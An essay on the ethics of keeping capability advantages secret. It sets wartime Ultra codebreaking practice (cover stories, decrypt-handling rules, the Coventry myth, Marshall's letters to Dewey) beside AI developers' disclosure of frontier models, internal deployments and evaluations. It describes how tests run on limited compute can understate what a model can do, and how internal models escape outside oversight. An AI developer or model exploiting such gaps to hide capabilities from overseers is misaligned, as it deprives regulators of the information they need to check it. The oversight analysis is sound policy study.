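# Keeping a capability advantage secret and the ethics of selective disclosure

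## What can be concealed, from whom, and at whose cost

A capability advantage is something one party can do that its rivals cannot yet do, or do not know anyone can do. Governments have held such advantages in codebreaking and weapons, and AI companies now hold them too. Whoever holds one has to decide which facts about it to reveal, to whom and when, a choice called selective disclosure. Using the advantage may reveal it, and keeping it secret may hurt people who had no say in the decision.

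Britain faced this problem in the Mediterranean in 1941. At the end of June, Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, broke a machine cipher that the Italians used for messages about the Axis ships carrying fuel and military supplies to Erwin Rommel's army in North Africa. A lecture from King's College London (1992) attributes sinkings of those ships directly to the Italian decrypts. A commander who knew from a decrypt where a convoy would be the next night could sink it, which would deprive Rommel of fuel and probably save British soldiers. But if warships kept turning up in the right place, the enemy would start to wonder how, and if they concluded that the British had broken the cipher, they would change it.

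Roughly, the attack is worth making if V > p × L, where V is the value of sinking this convoy, p is the extra chance that the attack exposes the codebreaking, and L is the value of all the later decrypts that would be lost through exposure. If those decrypts are worth a hundred convoys, the attack is worth making only when it adds less than one percentage point to the risk of exposure. Nobody in 1941 could measure p. It also matters that the soldiers facing Rommel this month gain from the attack, while other soldiers and sailors, later and elsewhere, bear the risk.

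The British found a way to make p smaller. They used decrypts to position their reconnaissance aircraft, as an essay from the Naval History and Heritage Command explains. *Churchill and Intelligence* (Gilbert, 2011) describes two convoys that British forces sank in November 1941 after decrypts had given their routes and timings. Winston Churchill worried that a naval signal from Malta contained details of the convoy, and he raised it with Stewart Menzies, head of the Secret Intelligence Service. Menzies replied that the signal rested on an aircraft sighting, which "quite naturally corresponded with our Most Secret information". Losses were soon large enough to need an innocent explanation. Of 43 ships that the Italians sent to Africa between 18 November and 13 December, 14 arrived, 16 sank and the rest turned back.

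### Three terms from AI

AI developers face similar choices about frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines them as the most capable foundation models, meaning general-purpose systems that take a great deal of data and computing to build and that many applications then run on. California's transparency statute for AI developers instead defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning (text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). A developer that reaches the same capability with less computing therefore has a frontier model in the ordinary sense but not in the legal one.

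A system card is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages and covers, among other topics, the model's hacking skill, its ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, and its tendency to misbehave. System cards normally accompany a product, but this was the first that Anthropic published for a model it had decided not to make generally available. Senate Bill 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, and a system card can serve as that report. The statute defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party for use, so a developer does not have to publish that report for a model it uses only internally.

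The remaining case is internal deployment. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, use the term for a system that is running but available only inside the organisation that made it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, deliberately use a wider definition that includes any model doing sensitive work for its developer, such as AI research or generating training data, even if outsiders can use it too. The wider definition is more useful here because a model on public sale may also be doing work inside the company that outsiders don't know about. The internal copy may also differ from the public one, since companies often run "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request.

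An AI developer often doesn't know what its model can do until someone tests it. This complication has no close wartime counterpart, since Bletchley's codebreakers knew whether they could read a message. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic never explicitly trained the model's hacking skills, which emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Mythos Preview turned a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

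A model's test results depend on how much computing the tester allows, so a test may not reveal everything the model can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute measured this effect in *More compute, more capability* by raising the budget. No model completed one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until the budget reached at least 30 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). A tester who stopped at 10 million would have honestly reported that no model could do it. On a benchmark of health questions, however, every model's scores levelled off within its usual budget. If scores are still climbing when a test ends, the published figure is only a lower bound. A developer can therefore understate a model's capability without hiding anything, and one that would rather not know the full capability can limit the computing used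 in its tests.

### Existence, strength, method and use

Someone keeping a capability secret might hide at least four things, the most basic of which is that the capability exists. Britain hid the existence of Ultra, the Allied name for intelligence from high-grade enemy ciphers, for almost three decades after the war; *The Other Ultra* (O'Hara and Cernuschi, 2013) dates its revelation to 1974. The AI cases so far are much milder. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. Developers can also acknowledge a model without saying much about which one it is. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses two internal models that appear in the company's August 2026 report as "Agent Model 1" and "Agent Model 2". Kwon and Casper worry that these disclosures depend on the developer's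 choice. An internal model generates none of the user complaints, press coverage and outside research that a product on the market does, and regulators have no reliable independent way to find out that it exists.

An adversary may know that a capability exists and still misjudge its strength. In February 1943 the Germans knew that the Allies were landing supplies at Tripoli. Churchill had given a gloomy account of the unloading so that General Montgomery could attack earlier and harder than the enemy expected, and he was alarmed when a passage from Admiral Cunningham revealed how well it was going. The nearest AI equivalent is what outsiders know today about unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. Readers of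 that story know that stronger models exist, but they have to rely on anonymous sources for how strong those models are.

A method can stay secret even after its results are known. In March 1943 decrypted messages showed that the Germans had become suspicious of how much the British knew, yet they still did not imagine that their Enigma cipher machines were vulnerable. AI companies now routinely publish what their models can do while withholding how they made them. Anthropic published pages of test results for Mythos Preview but described the training data as "a proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had already described laboratories withholding how they made their flagship models, including how much computing they used, because a rival could use that figure to work out what a copy would cost.

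Finally, the holder of a capability can conceal how it is used. Before Rommel attacked at Medenine in Tunisia on 6 March 1943, decrypted messages had revealed his plan, and Montgomery rushed 400 tanks up a single road to meet the attack. Rommel did not know that he had lost both surprise and superiority, and by the next day the British had counted 52 of his 140 tanks derelict. In AI, the hidden use is mostly what a model does inside the company. Anthropic has disclosed that staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its own development, and OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used its Codex system to debug the training of Codex releases. Charnock and colleagues want more specific information about how long the models run without human steering and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Those figures are much more useful for judging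 risk than the fact that engineers use AI to write code.

### Rivals, defenders, overseers and the public

A reason for secrecy is always a reason to keep something from particular people. They may be rivals, who would copy the capability or find a counter to it. They may be defenders, who could protect themselves if they knew, such as soldiers in the path of an attack or programmers whose software has a flaw. They may also be overseers, meaning the regulators, legislators and auditors whose job is to check the holder, or the public at large.

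Software flaws are the clearest example of how a reason for secrecy can apply to one audience but not another. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, more than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found still had no fix. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, so Anthropic kept them from the public. This reason does not justify hiding a flaw from the software's maintainers, who can fix it, and Anthropic's process was to report flaws to them privately.

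Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, discuss software that makes decisions on matters such as loans and jobs. They argue that treating disclosure as all or nothing produces worse results than necessary, because competitors, affected people and the public use information for different purposes. An auditor, an expert agency or a court acting under a protective order can examine information that competitors must not see. California took this approach to internal AI models. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, legislators removed risk assessments of these models from the public disclosure requirements, and summaries instead go in confidence to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Outside testers sometimes get similar access by agreement. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a model that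 the public could not use. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. By contrast, the research group Epoch AI worked from public evidence when it looked at how big a leap Mythos was.

A decent objection to telling overseers is that every extra reader could leak the information. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of what regulators ask for is confidential even within a laboratory, and that poor government security could spread dangerous capabilities. The argument for keeping secrets from rivals therefore applies partly to overseers, depending on how well they keep secrets. This is a better reason to tell few people and maintain good security than to tell no one. Cofone and Strandburg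 raise a separate worry that the intermediary may have interests of its own, particularly if the company under audit pays for the audit.

Other reasons for secrecy don't carry over to regulators at all. Charnock and colleagues say one drawback of disclosure for developers is that news of highly autonomous models with little human oversight could attract regulatory scrutiny. That is a real drawback for the developer, but it doesn't justify keeping the news from a regulator, whose job is to provide that scrutiny. A claim of trade secrecy may be true and also convenient for whoever makes it, which is why Cofone and Strandburg think nobody should take such claims at face value.

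The public is the hardest audience to inform separately, because rivals hear whatever it hears. The public was uneasy when the Allies suffered setbacks in Tunisia in late 1942, but the government could not explain the reasons in detail without revealing how it knew them. The secrecy was aimed at the Germans, but it also kept the explanation from British and American citizens.

### Silence, restraint, cover stories and lies

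The method of concealment matters as much as the audience. Silence is the mildest method, and some forms of it are better than others. Senate Bill 53 lets a developer redact parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must keep the full text for five years and describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, so readers at least know that something is missing. Carlini and colleagues went further for the flaws they left unpublished. They printed hash commitments, digital fingerprints of the secret documents, which will later let anyone check that the documents existed when the fingerprints were printed and have not changed since.

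Holding back from use means letting the convoy through instead of attacking it. This protects the secret best but requires the greatest sacrifice, since someone has to go without the benefit. The November 1941 sinkings are not an example, because the British attacked. Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview is not quite an example either. The company restricted access by withholding the model from general release, but it did not hide the capability, since it announced how powerful the model was.

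A cover story lets the holder use the advantage while giving a false explanation for it. When Churchill sent General Wavell the full text of a decrypt in May 1941, it carried the prefix OL, for "Orange Leonard". Labels of this kind marked reports from a single spy, so anyone else who saw the message would assume it came from an agent. The Malta sighting is a subtler case because the aircraft really did see the convoy, and only the impression that the sighting came first was false.

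A direct lie states a falsehood, and the gloomy account of Tripoli at least comes close to one. Senate Bill 53 allows redaction but prohibits materially "false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, and "misleading" would presumably include a cover story made up of true sentences. The statute exempts statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Developers often don't know what their models can do, so that exemption could cover many statements.

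### Five questions for every case

With these distinctions in hand, each case of concealment can face the same questions:

- What did the holder hide: existence, strength, method or use?
- From whom?
- Who paid for the secrecy?
- Who could review the decision?
- What ended it?

What is concealed, from whom, and who is harmed are mostly questions of fact, and ethical tests of secrecy depend on the answers. In 1941, the British hid how they found Axis convoys, and with it the existence of Ultra, from the Axis, most of their own forces, and the public. As long as attacks went ahead with their source disguised, the secrecy did little harm to soldiers in the desert. If a commander had let a convoy through to protect the secret, those soldiers would have faced the tanks it supplied without knowing why. In the exchange that Gilbert records, review consisted of the Prime Minister asking the head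 of the Secret Intelligence Service a question. The secrecy ended when Ultra was revealed in 1974, far too late for anyone to change a decision.

For AI models inside a company, the question about review is the most likely to go unanswered. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which overseers need information about internal systems before they can oversee them, but only oversight could compel a company to provide that information.

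## Ultra: using broken ciphers without giving them away

Ultra was useful only while the Germans trusted Enigma, a cipher machine whose procedures they could change at any time. The machine used rotating wheels and a plugboard to replace each letter an operator typed with another. Sender and receiver had to use the same wheels, in the same order and starting positions, and the same plug connections, and most networks changed their settings every day. *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, 1977) puts the number of possible settings for the navy's version at around 160 trillion.

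Nobody could try all the settings, so the codebreakers looked for ways to narrow the search. Polish mathematicians had worked out the machine's internal wiring before the war, with help from documents that French intelligence got from a German traitor. Staff at Bletchley guessed at phrases a message probably contained, such as the routine wording of weather reports, and machines called bombes then searched for settings that fitted the guess. Careless operators made this easier, especially in the German air force. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, writes in *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1993) that the army and navy settings also required captured material. For the navy's main cipher, that material came from the submarine U-110, which the British captured in May 1941. Once Bletchley had a network's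 settings for the day, it could read every further message as soon as someone intercepted it. The work started again at midnight, and at one time the Germans were running about fifty networks with separate settings.

The Germans could end this access by changing their cipher. On 1 February 1942 their navy gave its Atlantic U-boats a version of Enigma with a fourth wheel, and Bletchley could not read their messages again until December. Hinsley (1992), in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, reports that U-boats had been sinking 282,000 tons of shipping a month before Bletchley broke the naval cipher in June 1941. Over the rest of that year the Admiralty used decrypts to steer convoys around them, and the figure fell to 120,000 tons. By one calculation that saved about 350 ships. The Germans added the fourth wheel without having established that the British were reading the old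 cipher. If they had established this, they would presumably have tried to change every network at once.

### Rules for handling a decrypt

The simplest protection was to tell few people. Gilbert relates that in October 1940 Churchill complained of the "vast congregation" who were seeing Enigma material, and within three weeks officials had fixed the list at thirty-one recipients. A year later he objected that a summary about German fuel ships was going to subsidiary headquarters in the desert, when only the three commanders-in-chief needed it. "They can give orders without giving reasons," he wrote. Most of the other rules follow from that principle, since a captain at sea can go where he is ordered without knowing how anyone chose the place.

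The Secret Intelligence Service attached special liaison officers to each main headquarters abroad. The officer brought the summary to the general, stayed while he read it, then took it back and destroyed it. The officer also had to advise the general on how to use the information without endangering its source. Deutsch, in *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II*, points out that these officers were mostly captains and majors, an unusual rank for advising an army commander.

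Generals normally read a paraphrase of the decrypted message. The Germans knew the wording of their own messages, so if they had captured an exact translation, they would have realised at once that their cipher had been broken. A summary might have come from any source. During the fighting in November 1941, Churchill asked General Auchinleck to let nothing from Ultra into the battle zone except as his own statement, with "no trace of origin and not too close a coincidence". Two days later he told Auchinleck to burn the Ultra papers while at the front.

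The German navy had almost the same rule for the Allied messages it was reading. *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a history by OP-20-G, the US Navy's codebreaking organisation, describes a German intelligence bulletin captured in Italy in 1944. The bulletin's printed introduction allowed staff to radio the contents of decrypts only in exceptional cases, in paraphrase and with no mention of the source, because a suspicious enemy could destroy months or years of work by changing his ciphers. German staff were lax about this, and by reading the U-boats' radio traffic, American analysts could show that some of the intelligence in it came from broken Allied ciphers.

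The British disguised the source of their decrypts by attributing them to human informants. The codename "Boniface" was chosen to suggest a well-placed agent in Berlin, and Churchill used it freely. "Presume you have read all the Boniface," he telegraphed to General Alexander in November 1942, according to Gilbert. Britain gave the Soviets a more elaborate story. It sent them summaries of decrypts about the Eastern Front and, as Hinsley recalled, said they came from high-ranking German officers who were slipping out news through Switzerland. The precaution was reasonable, since the Germans were reading some Soviet ciphers and might have seen the material repeated there. Moscow knew the truth anyway, because a Soviet agent inside Bletchley was passing actual decrypts to the Soviet embassy in London.

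The most demanding rule was that before British forces could sink a ship they had learned of from Ultra, an aircraft or submarine had to sight it and send a signal that the enemy would intercept. The crew did not know they had been sent to where the ship would be. Commanders also sent searches to areas where they expected to find nothing, so that airmen would not wonder why one patrol always succeeded. Hinsley said that at two or three stages of the war the British sank between 40% and 60% of the ships leaving for North Africa, and that staff followed this procedure for every one. The Germans and Italians concluded from so many sightings that Britain had 400 submarines in the Mediterranean, when it had 25, and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, when it had three aircraft there.

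### The arithmetic of holding back

All these rules lowered p, the added chance of exposure in the earlier test for attacking a convoy, V > p × L. Suppose, for illustration, that sinking a convoy is worth 10 (V) and the source will be worth 400 over the rest of the war (L). If the attack adds five percentage points to the chance of exposure, the expected loss is 0.05 × 400 = 20, and the commander should let the convoy through. If a reconnaissance flight reduces the added risk to one percentage point, the expected loss falls to 4 and the attack is worth making.

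Small risks build up with repetition. If each attack carries a 1% risk of exposing the source, the chance of exposure over 20 attacks is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The attacks may still be worthwhile. If the source would be worth another 400 after the last attack, the expected loss is about 73. Exposure might end the series early, but on average about 18.2 of the 20 attacks would take place, and at 10 each they would gain about 182. If the risk is 5% per attack, the chance of exposure rises to 64% and the expected loss to 257, while the gain falls to about 128. So a commander who can't reduce the risk should attack rarely, and only when the target is very valuable.

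The calculation is too simple because it treats the risk from each attack as independent. An investigator who puts one attack on a convoy down to bad luck may become suspicious by the tenth, so the risk can rise with each success. But a good cover story can also make the next one easier to believe. Once the Italians had convinced themselves that there were 400 submarines, another sighting by a submarine would hardly have surprised them.

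The source's remaining value shrinks as the war nears its end, so the same attack might fail the test in 1941 and pass it in 1945. Estimates of that value should exclude whatever the codebreakers could recover after a change of cipher, as they eventually did with the four-wheel machine. The value comes entirely from future uses, so there is no benefit in protecting a source that nobody will ever act on.

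### Convoys, supply ships and an admiral

In the second week of March 1943, decrypts showed that four merchant ships and a tanker would sail for Tunisia in two convoys. Field Marshal Kesselring, the German commander in the Mediterranean, had called their cargoes decisive for future operations in North Africa. British air and naval forces sank the tanker and two of the merchant ships. But the planners had not arranged enough sightings beforehand to disguise the source, and a decrypt of 14 March showed that the German air force was blaming the losses on a breach of security. Churchill responded that commanders should not have Enigma material unless it was "used only on great occasions or when thoroughly camouflaged". His response fairly states the rule that either the gain must be large or the added risk must be small.

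Gilbert's account of this episode also shows that the British learned of the German suspicions from decrypted Enigma messages, an advantage few keepers of secrets have. Although they could not calculate the risk that the next attack would expose the secret, they could see whether the last one had caused alarm and, if it had, be more careful for a while. Deutsch adds that when suspicions did appear, the Allies could tailor a deception to the particular doubt.

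There is a popular story of such a deception, but the evidence for it is much thinner than for the March 1943 sinkings. In the story, five ships left Naples with supplies at a critical moment, and Churchill himself approved the attack although there was no time to arrange a sighting. To explain the loss of all five, the Allies then radioed congratulations to an invented spy in Naples, in a cipher they expected the Germans to read. This would have been sensible, since it gave German investigators a traitor to look for. The further claim that the Germans read the message and believed it is even more doubtful.

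The British took a bigger risk with the naval Enigma almost as soon as they could read it. The Germans had sent tankers and supply ships into the Atlantic to support the battleship *Bismarck*, which the Royal Navy sank in May 1941. Instructions broadcast to U-boats gave these ships away, and Beesly and colleagues credit the decrypts with the destruction of seven of them. The loss of seven ships from the same operation was much harder to put down to bad luck than the loss of one would have been. The source was also near its most valuable, with almost four years of war in Europe still to come. In return, the sinkings destroyed the supply organisation on which German surface raiders relied. The Germans kept using the cipher, but that partly reflects how their investigators judged the losses and doesn't prove that the risk was a good one.

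The American decision to kill Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of the Japanese fleet, risked revealing that the Americans were reading Japanese messages. On 14 April 1943 codebreakers read details of his coming visit to Balalae Island in the Solomons, and on 18 April American fighters shot down his aircraft. A patrol might plausibly find a large, slow convoy, but it is much harder to explain how fighters met one particular aircraft on a journey planned only days before. The attack also endangered the Americans' access to a naval code that had helped them win at Midway the year before. The case for it therefore depended on how much worse Japan's next naval commander would be, and many people regarded Yamamoto as irreplaceable.

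### Was Freyberg forbidden to act on Crete?

In these cases commanders used the intelligence and tried to hide where it came from. Some historians believe that on Crete in May 1941 the security rules stopped Major-General Bernard Freyberg, who commanded about 42,000 Allied troops there, from using it at all. A message to headquarters in Cairo and Crete on 6 May said that German parachutists would seize the airfields at Maleme, Heraklion and Retimo, and that other troops would follow by air and sea. The attack came on 20 May. At Maleme, New Zealand troops withdrew from a hill near the airfield because they mistakenly believed they could not hold it. The Germans then landed reinforcements at the airfield and went on to take the island.

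According to Gilbert, the Secret Intelligence Service had warned Freyberg not to act on the decrypts unless he had at least one other source. He had none, so he could not concentrate his defences at Maleme. Freyberg's son Paul made a similar claim in a letter to The Spectator (1991), but said the ban came from General Wavell, the commander-in-chief in the Middle East. He was disputing the historian Antony Beevor, one of several who have blamed Freyberg. Critics say Freyberg kept worrying about an invasion from the sea when he should have been strengthening the airfield.

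The best document the son cites is a letter from Wavell dated 8 May 1941, but it supports a narrower claim than his. By the son's description, it shows that Wavell had briefed Freyberg about Ultra and forbidden him to mention the source to anyone else on Crete. Freyberg could have obeyed that order and still moved his battalions.

Freyberg's headquarters passed on much of the substance of the intelligence. *The Battle of Crete 1941*, an essay on the intelligence in the battle, reprints a paper that his staff issued on 12 May. The paper named the three airfields as almost certainly the first objective and treated landings from the sea as secondary. As a plausible but false basis for this forecast, it cited earlier German air attacks and reports of German resources in the Balkans. So Freyberg's staff made some use of the intelligence, whether or not this was allowed. A ban on larger troop movements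 remains possible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from later accounts, which disagree about who imposed it.

The same essay questions whether Freyberg knew as much as his critics assume. The fullest summary, sent on 13 May, gave no date for the attack. It mentioned gliders only as probable in later waves, but the first troops to land came by glider. Cairo had received other messages about gliders that apparently never went to Crete. The summary also mentioned 10,000 men coming by sea, which would have given any commander a reason to keep some troops near the beaches. Hinsley remembered that people at Bletchley felt strongly, for the first time in the war, that someone had misused their work, but by 1993 he thought they might have been wrong.

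If there was a ban on moving troops, it was probably a mistake, judging by the likely gains and losses. Airfields are an obvious place to expect parachutists, so a general who reinforces one reveals little. Requiring a second source also works much better at sea, where an aircraft can go and find the convoy, than for a plan that exists only on paper in Athens until the morning of the attack.

### The claim that Churchill sacrificed Coventry

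The best-known story of a government sacrificing lives to keep a secret is almost certainly false. On the night of 14 November 1940, about 300 German bombers attacked Coventry and killed 507 civilians. According to the story, Churchill knew from Enigma that the city was the target and left it undefended so that the Germans would not suspect that their cipher had been broken.

McIver's *Myth* (2002) traces the story to three books, by F. W. Winterbotham, Anthony Cave Brown and William Stevenson. Winterbotham began it in *The Ultra Secret*, the 1974 memoir that brought Ultra to wide public notice. He had been in charge of the liaison officers, so readers had good reason to take him seriously. But he wrote from memory, without access to the archives, and he is the only source for a telephone call he says was made to Downing Street on the afternoon of the raid.

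The story is true only if Churchill knew the target in time and then held back a defence he would otherwise have ordered. The surviving files count against both. Decrypts had revealed a large raid codenamed "Moonlight Sonata". Gilbert (2008), working from Air Ministry papers, found that the intelligence report of 12 November listed five possible targets, all in or around London, the Thames Valley, Kent and Essex. The summary Churchill read on 14 November placed the target "probably in the vicinity of London".

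Two pieces of evidence pointed to Coventry. An official note in The National Archives' *"Moonlight Sonata" and Operation "Cold Water"* records that a captured airman told his room-mate of a "colossal raid" on Coventry and Birmingham between 15 and 20 November. Analysts doubted him because they had seemingly later and firmer information pointing to London. The second, more awkward piece was a decrypt that reached the Air Ministry scientist R. V. Jones in the early hours of 12 November and indicated a raid on Coventry, Wolverhampton and Birmingham. An article from the International Churchill Society explains that the decrypt did not mention "Moonlight Sonata", and nobody made the connection. Gilbert's statement that the decrypts gave no clue to the target is therefore a little too strong. Someone might have put the pieces together, but missing the connection was an intelligence failure, not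 the deliberate sacrifice alleged in the story.

Churchill's movements are consistent with the files. He had set off for a weekend in the country, but turned back after reading a new message in his car because he expected a heavy attack on London. He sent the Downing Street typists home and two of his secretaries to a deep shelter, then spent the night on the Air Ministry roof waiting for bombers that never came. It's hard to see why he would have done this if he knew the bombers were going to Coventry.

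No one held back Coventry's defence, though it failed to save the city. The Air Staff issued orders for its counter-plan, "Cold Water", at three in the morning on 14 November, before it knew the target. The plan included jamming the radio beams that guided German bombers, attacking their airfields and concentrating fighters and guns against the raid. The beams revealed the target later that day. The RAF then bombed the airfields and kept fighters over the city, and fire engines came in from surrounding towns. Coventry already had five times as many anti-aircraft guns per head as London, because Churchill had ordered reinforcements a week earlier.

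The beams also mean that Churchill did not face the supposed dilemma. Once British receivers had picked them up, the RAF had the independent reason to defend Coventry that the handling rules required, so acting on it added almost no risk to Ultra.

### What the protection cost

The actual harm from this secrecy was less dramatic, and much of it fell on the Allies' own commanders. Because so few people received Ultra, some senior officers made decisions without the best evidence. Arthur Harris, who ran the RAF's bombing campaign, was never on the list of recipients. He received some information drawn from Enigma but wasn't told why he could trust it. The historian Frederick Taylor argues that this is partly why Harris resisted orders to bomb German oil plants later in the war. His superiors knew from high-level German messages how much the attacks hurt, while Harris dismissed oil as a "panacea".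 Attributing intelligence to an invented agent has a similar drawback. Agents can be mistaken or lying, so an officer who believes he is reading an agent's report will sensibly give it less weight than a German general's own words.

Some commanders were reluctant to use the intelligence even when they knew its source. Deutsch describes a distaste among some soldiers for codebreaking, and for intelligence generally. Churchill helped overcome it, because everyone on the list knew he received the same messages and would ask what they had done about them. The Royal Navy had already suffered from keeping its codebreakers too separate from its commanders. After the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the codebreakers learned the German fleet's route home but had no authority to tell the British admiral at sea. They gave the decrypts to operations staff, who did not understand them and never passed them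 on.

Security also took time. During the Norwegian campaign of 1940 Bletchley produced many decrypts, but Hinsley says the forces could not make practical use of them because they lacked secure ways to send them. In July 1942 the authorities made a rare exception to the rules and let codebreakers in Cairo decrypt one especially valuable Enigma key on the spot to save time, which suggests that the usual arrangement delayed intelligence by hours that commanders could have used. In the Atlantic, the Allies often knew where a U-boat was but waited for a cover story before attacking it, which left it free to sink ships in the meantime.

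The secrecy rules also disadvantaged allies. Churchill wanted to give the Soviets more than the guardians of Ultra would allow, and they argued about it throughout the war. The rules also kept information from voters and some of the war's victims, which raises separate questions about who may consent to such a secret.

### Why German inquiries cleared Enigma

German officers suspected more than once that their ciphers had been broken. The Italians warned them that the Allies were behaving as if they could read German messages. In one case, three U-boats met at a tiny island in the Caribbean and a British destroyer promptly arrived. The boats escaped, their crews reported the incident, and Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, ordered a review. The reviewers concluded that if there was a leak, Enigma was not the source.

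The Germans had sensible reasons to trust Enigma. They assumed that the enemy would sometimes capture a machine and its current settings, and would then read one network for a limited time. After the settings changed, the enemy would have to search an enormous number of combinations, and would find the answer too late to use it. Hinsley thought this belief was very nearly correct. The Germans were right that a roomful of clever people could not break Enigma every day, but they missed how fast the bombes could search.

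The reviewers may also have been too close to the system. OP-20-G's outline of the German naval communications service puts codes, ciphers and their security in a single section. If Dönitz's experts came from that section, they were judging their own work. Their success against Allied codes gave them another reason for confidence. Until June 1943 the German navy was reading many of the signals that directed Allied convoys. The Germans could reason that if the British had been reading Enigma, they would have noticed this and changed the code. Beesly and colleagues call the situation "rather ridiculous", since each side was reading the other's messages without realising that its own were being read. Britain's carelessness with its own cipher thus unintentionally helped to hide the fact that it was reading Enigma, though sailors on the convoys suffered as a result.

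Investigators also had other explanations to consider, several of which the British supplied. In the Mediterranean, they could blame the sightings. In the Atlantic, the Admiralty used Ultra mainly to avoid U-boats, and a sighting could not explain why more and more submarines were finding fewer and fewer convoys. So the British spread a rumour that they had radar that could detect a submerged submarine from hundreds of miles away. Captured RAF pilots repeated it under interrogation, and captured U-boat men wrote home about it from prison camps. When Dönitz's cipher experts insisted that Enigma was safe, radar was the obvious remaining explanation.

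Dönitz never seems to have been fully satisfied that his ciphers were secure. Late in the war he began to introduce ciphers that only a single ship could read, and Bletchley could not break these quickly enough to use the messages. Patrick Beesly, who had tracked U-boats for the Admiralty, was amazed that Dönitz had not made more radical changes sooner. By the time the new ciphers appeared, U-boats were operating alone and sending far fewer signals. German shipyards were also building faster submarines that the Allies would have struggled to find, but the war ended before they entered service.

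## What wartime codebreaking kept from voters, victims and historians

To hide their codebreaking from the Germans and Japanese, the Allies had to hide it from nearly everyone else. American voters chose a president in 1944 without knowing about it. Jews in Europe did not learn what British codebreakers knew in 1941 about mass shootings further east, and historians wrote about the war for almost thirty years without the evidence from Ultra. None of these people could have changed how Germany used Enigma. The case for keeping the secret from them was stronger for some groups, and at some times, than for others.

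### Marshall's letters to Dewey

In September 1944 Thomas Dewey, the Republican governor of New York, was running against President Franklin Roosevelt, who was seeking a fourth term. Roosevelt's opponents blamed him for the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and some accused him of leaving the base exposed to bring the United States into the war. A HistoryNet article describes talk in Washington that Dewey was about to give a damaging speech about the attack. Dewey had learned that Americans were reading Japan's diplomatic cipher before it happened, which he could use against Roosevelt. On 6 December 1941 officials had deciphered a long message from Tokyo to its ambassador in Washington. Roosevelt read it and told his confidant Harry Hopkins, "This means war."

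General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, believed that someone in the armed services had told Dewey the codebreaking secret, according to a memo by Hopkins in the Washington Examiner's *Memo reveals how much FDR 'hated' foe Thomas Dewey*. On 25 September he sent Colonel Carter Clarke, in civilian clothes, to hand Dewey a letter in Tulsa. The NSA, the American codebreaking agency, has since released the letter. In it, Marshall asked Dewey either to keep the contents to himself or to stop reading and give the letter back. Dewey saw the word "cryptograph" further down the page and gave it back. He told Clarke he already knew that the Americans had been reading Japanese codes before Pearl Harbor and that at least two of those codes were still in use. He refused to make a promise that might stop him from discussing what he had learned elsewhere. He also doubted that Marshall was acting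 alone, and told Clarke, "I am confident that Franklin Roosevelt is behind this whole thing."

Two days later Marshall wrote again and dropped the condition Dewey had objected to. Dewey would be free to use anything he already knew or later learned from someone else. Marshall also gave his word that neither Roosevelt nor the Secretary of War knew about the letters. Dewey read the second letter in Albany, after telephoning Marshall to ask if an associate, Elliott Bell, could read it too.

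Marshall shared several more secrets with Dewey to persuade him to keep the first. The second letter, which the NSA has also released, describes a machine that the Americans had built to decipher Japanese diplomatic messages. Marshall said that none of the messages had mentioned Hawaii until the last one, which reached his staff on 8 December, the day after the attack. Japan was still using the same codes in 1944, and its ambassador in Berlin used them to report home on his talks with Hitler. Those reports were the Americans' main source on Hitler's intentions in Europe. Marshall added that without codebreaking the American fleet would have been about 3,000 miles out of place for the Battle of Midway, and that submarine crews were sinking Japanese convoys because they knew when and where the convoys would sail.

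Marshall had one good piece of evidence that the source was fragile. American agents had secretly searched the Japanese embassy's offices in Portugal without telling the codebreakers. Japan then changed its military attachés' code worldwide, and more than a year later the Americans still could not read the new one. His other example is less convincing. Marshall thought a recent speech by Congressman Harness would "clearly suggest" to the Japanese that the Americans were reading their codes, but he did not report that Japan had changed anything in response, though the Japanese would surely have paid more attention to a presidential candidate.

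Dewey kept quiet, and Roosevelt won on 7 November. It's impossible to say whether a speech would have changed the result.

While the war lasted, the reason for keeping the secret from Tokyo also justified keeping it from American voters, because nobody could tell them without telling Tokyo. But the secrecy also protected Roosevelt. Voters were deciding whether to re-elect him, and the intercepts contained some of the best evidence about what his government knew before Pearl Harbor. The Roberts report, from an earlier official inquiry, had already left out every reference to the intercepts, and Marshall admitted that parts of it "necessarily appeared incomplete" as a result.

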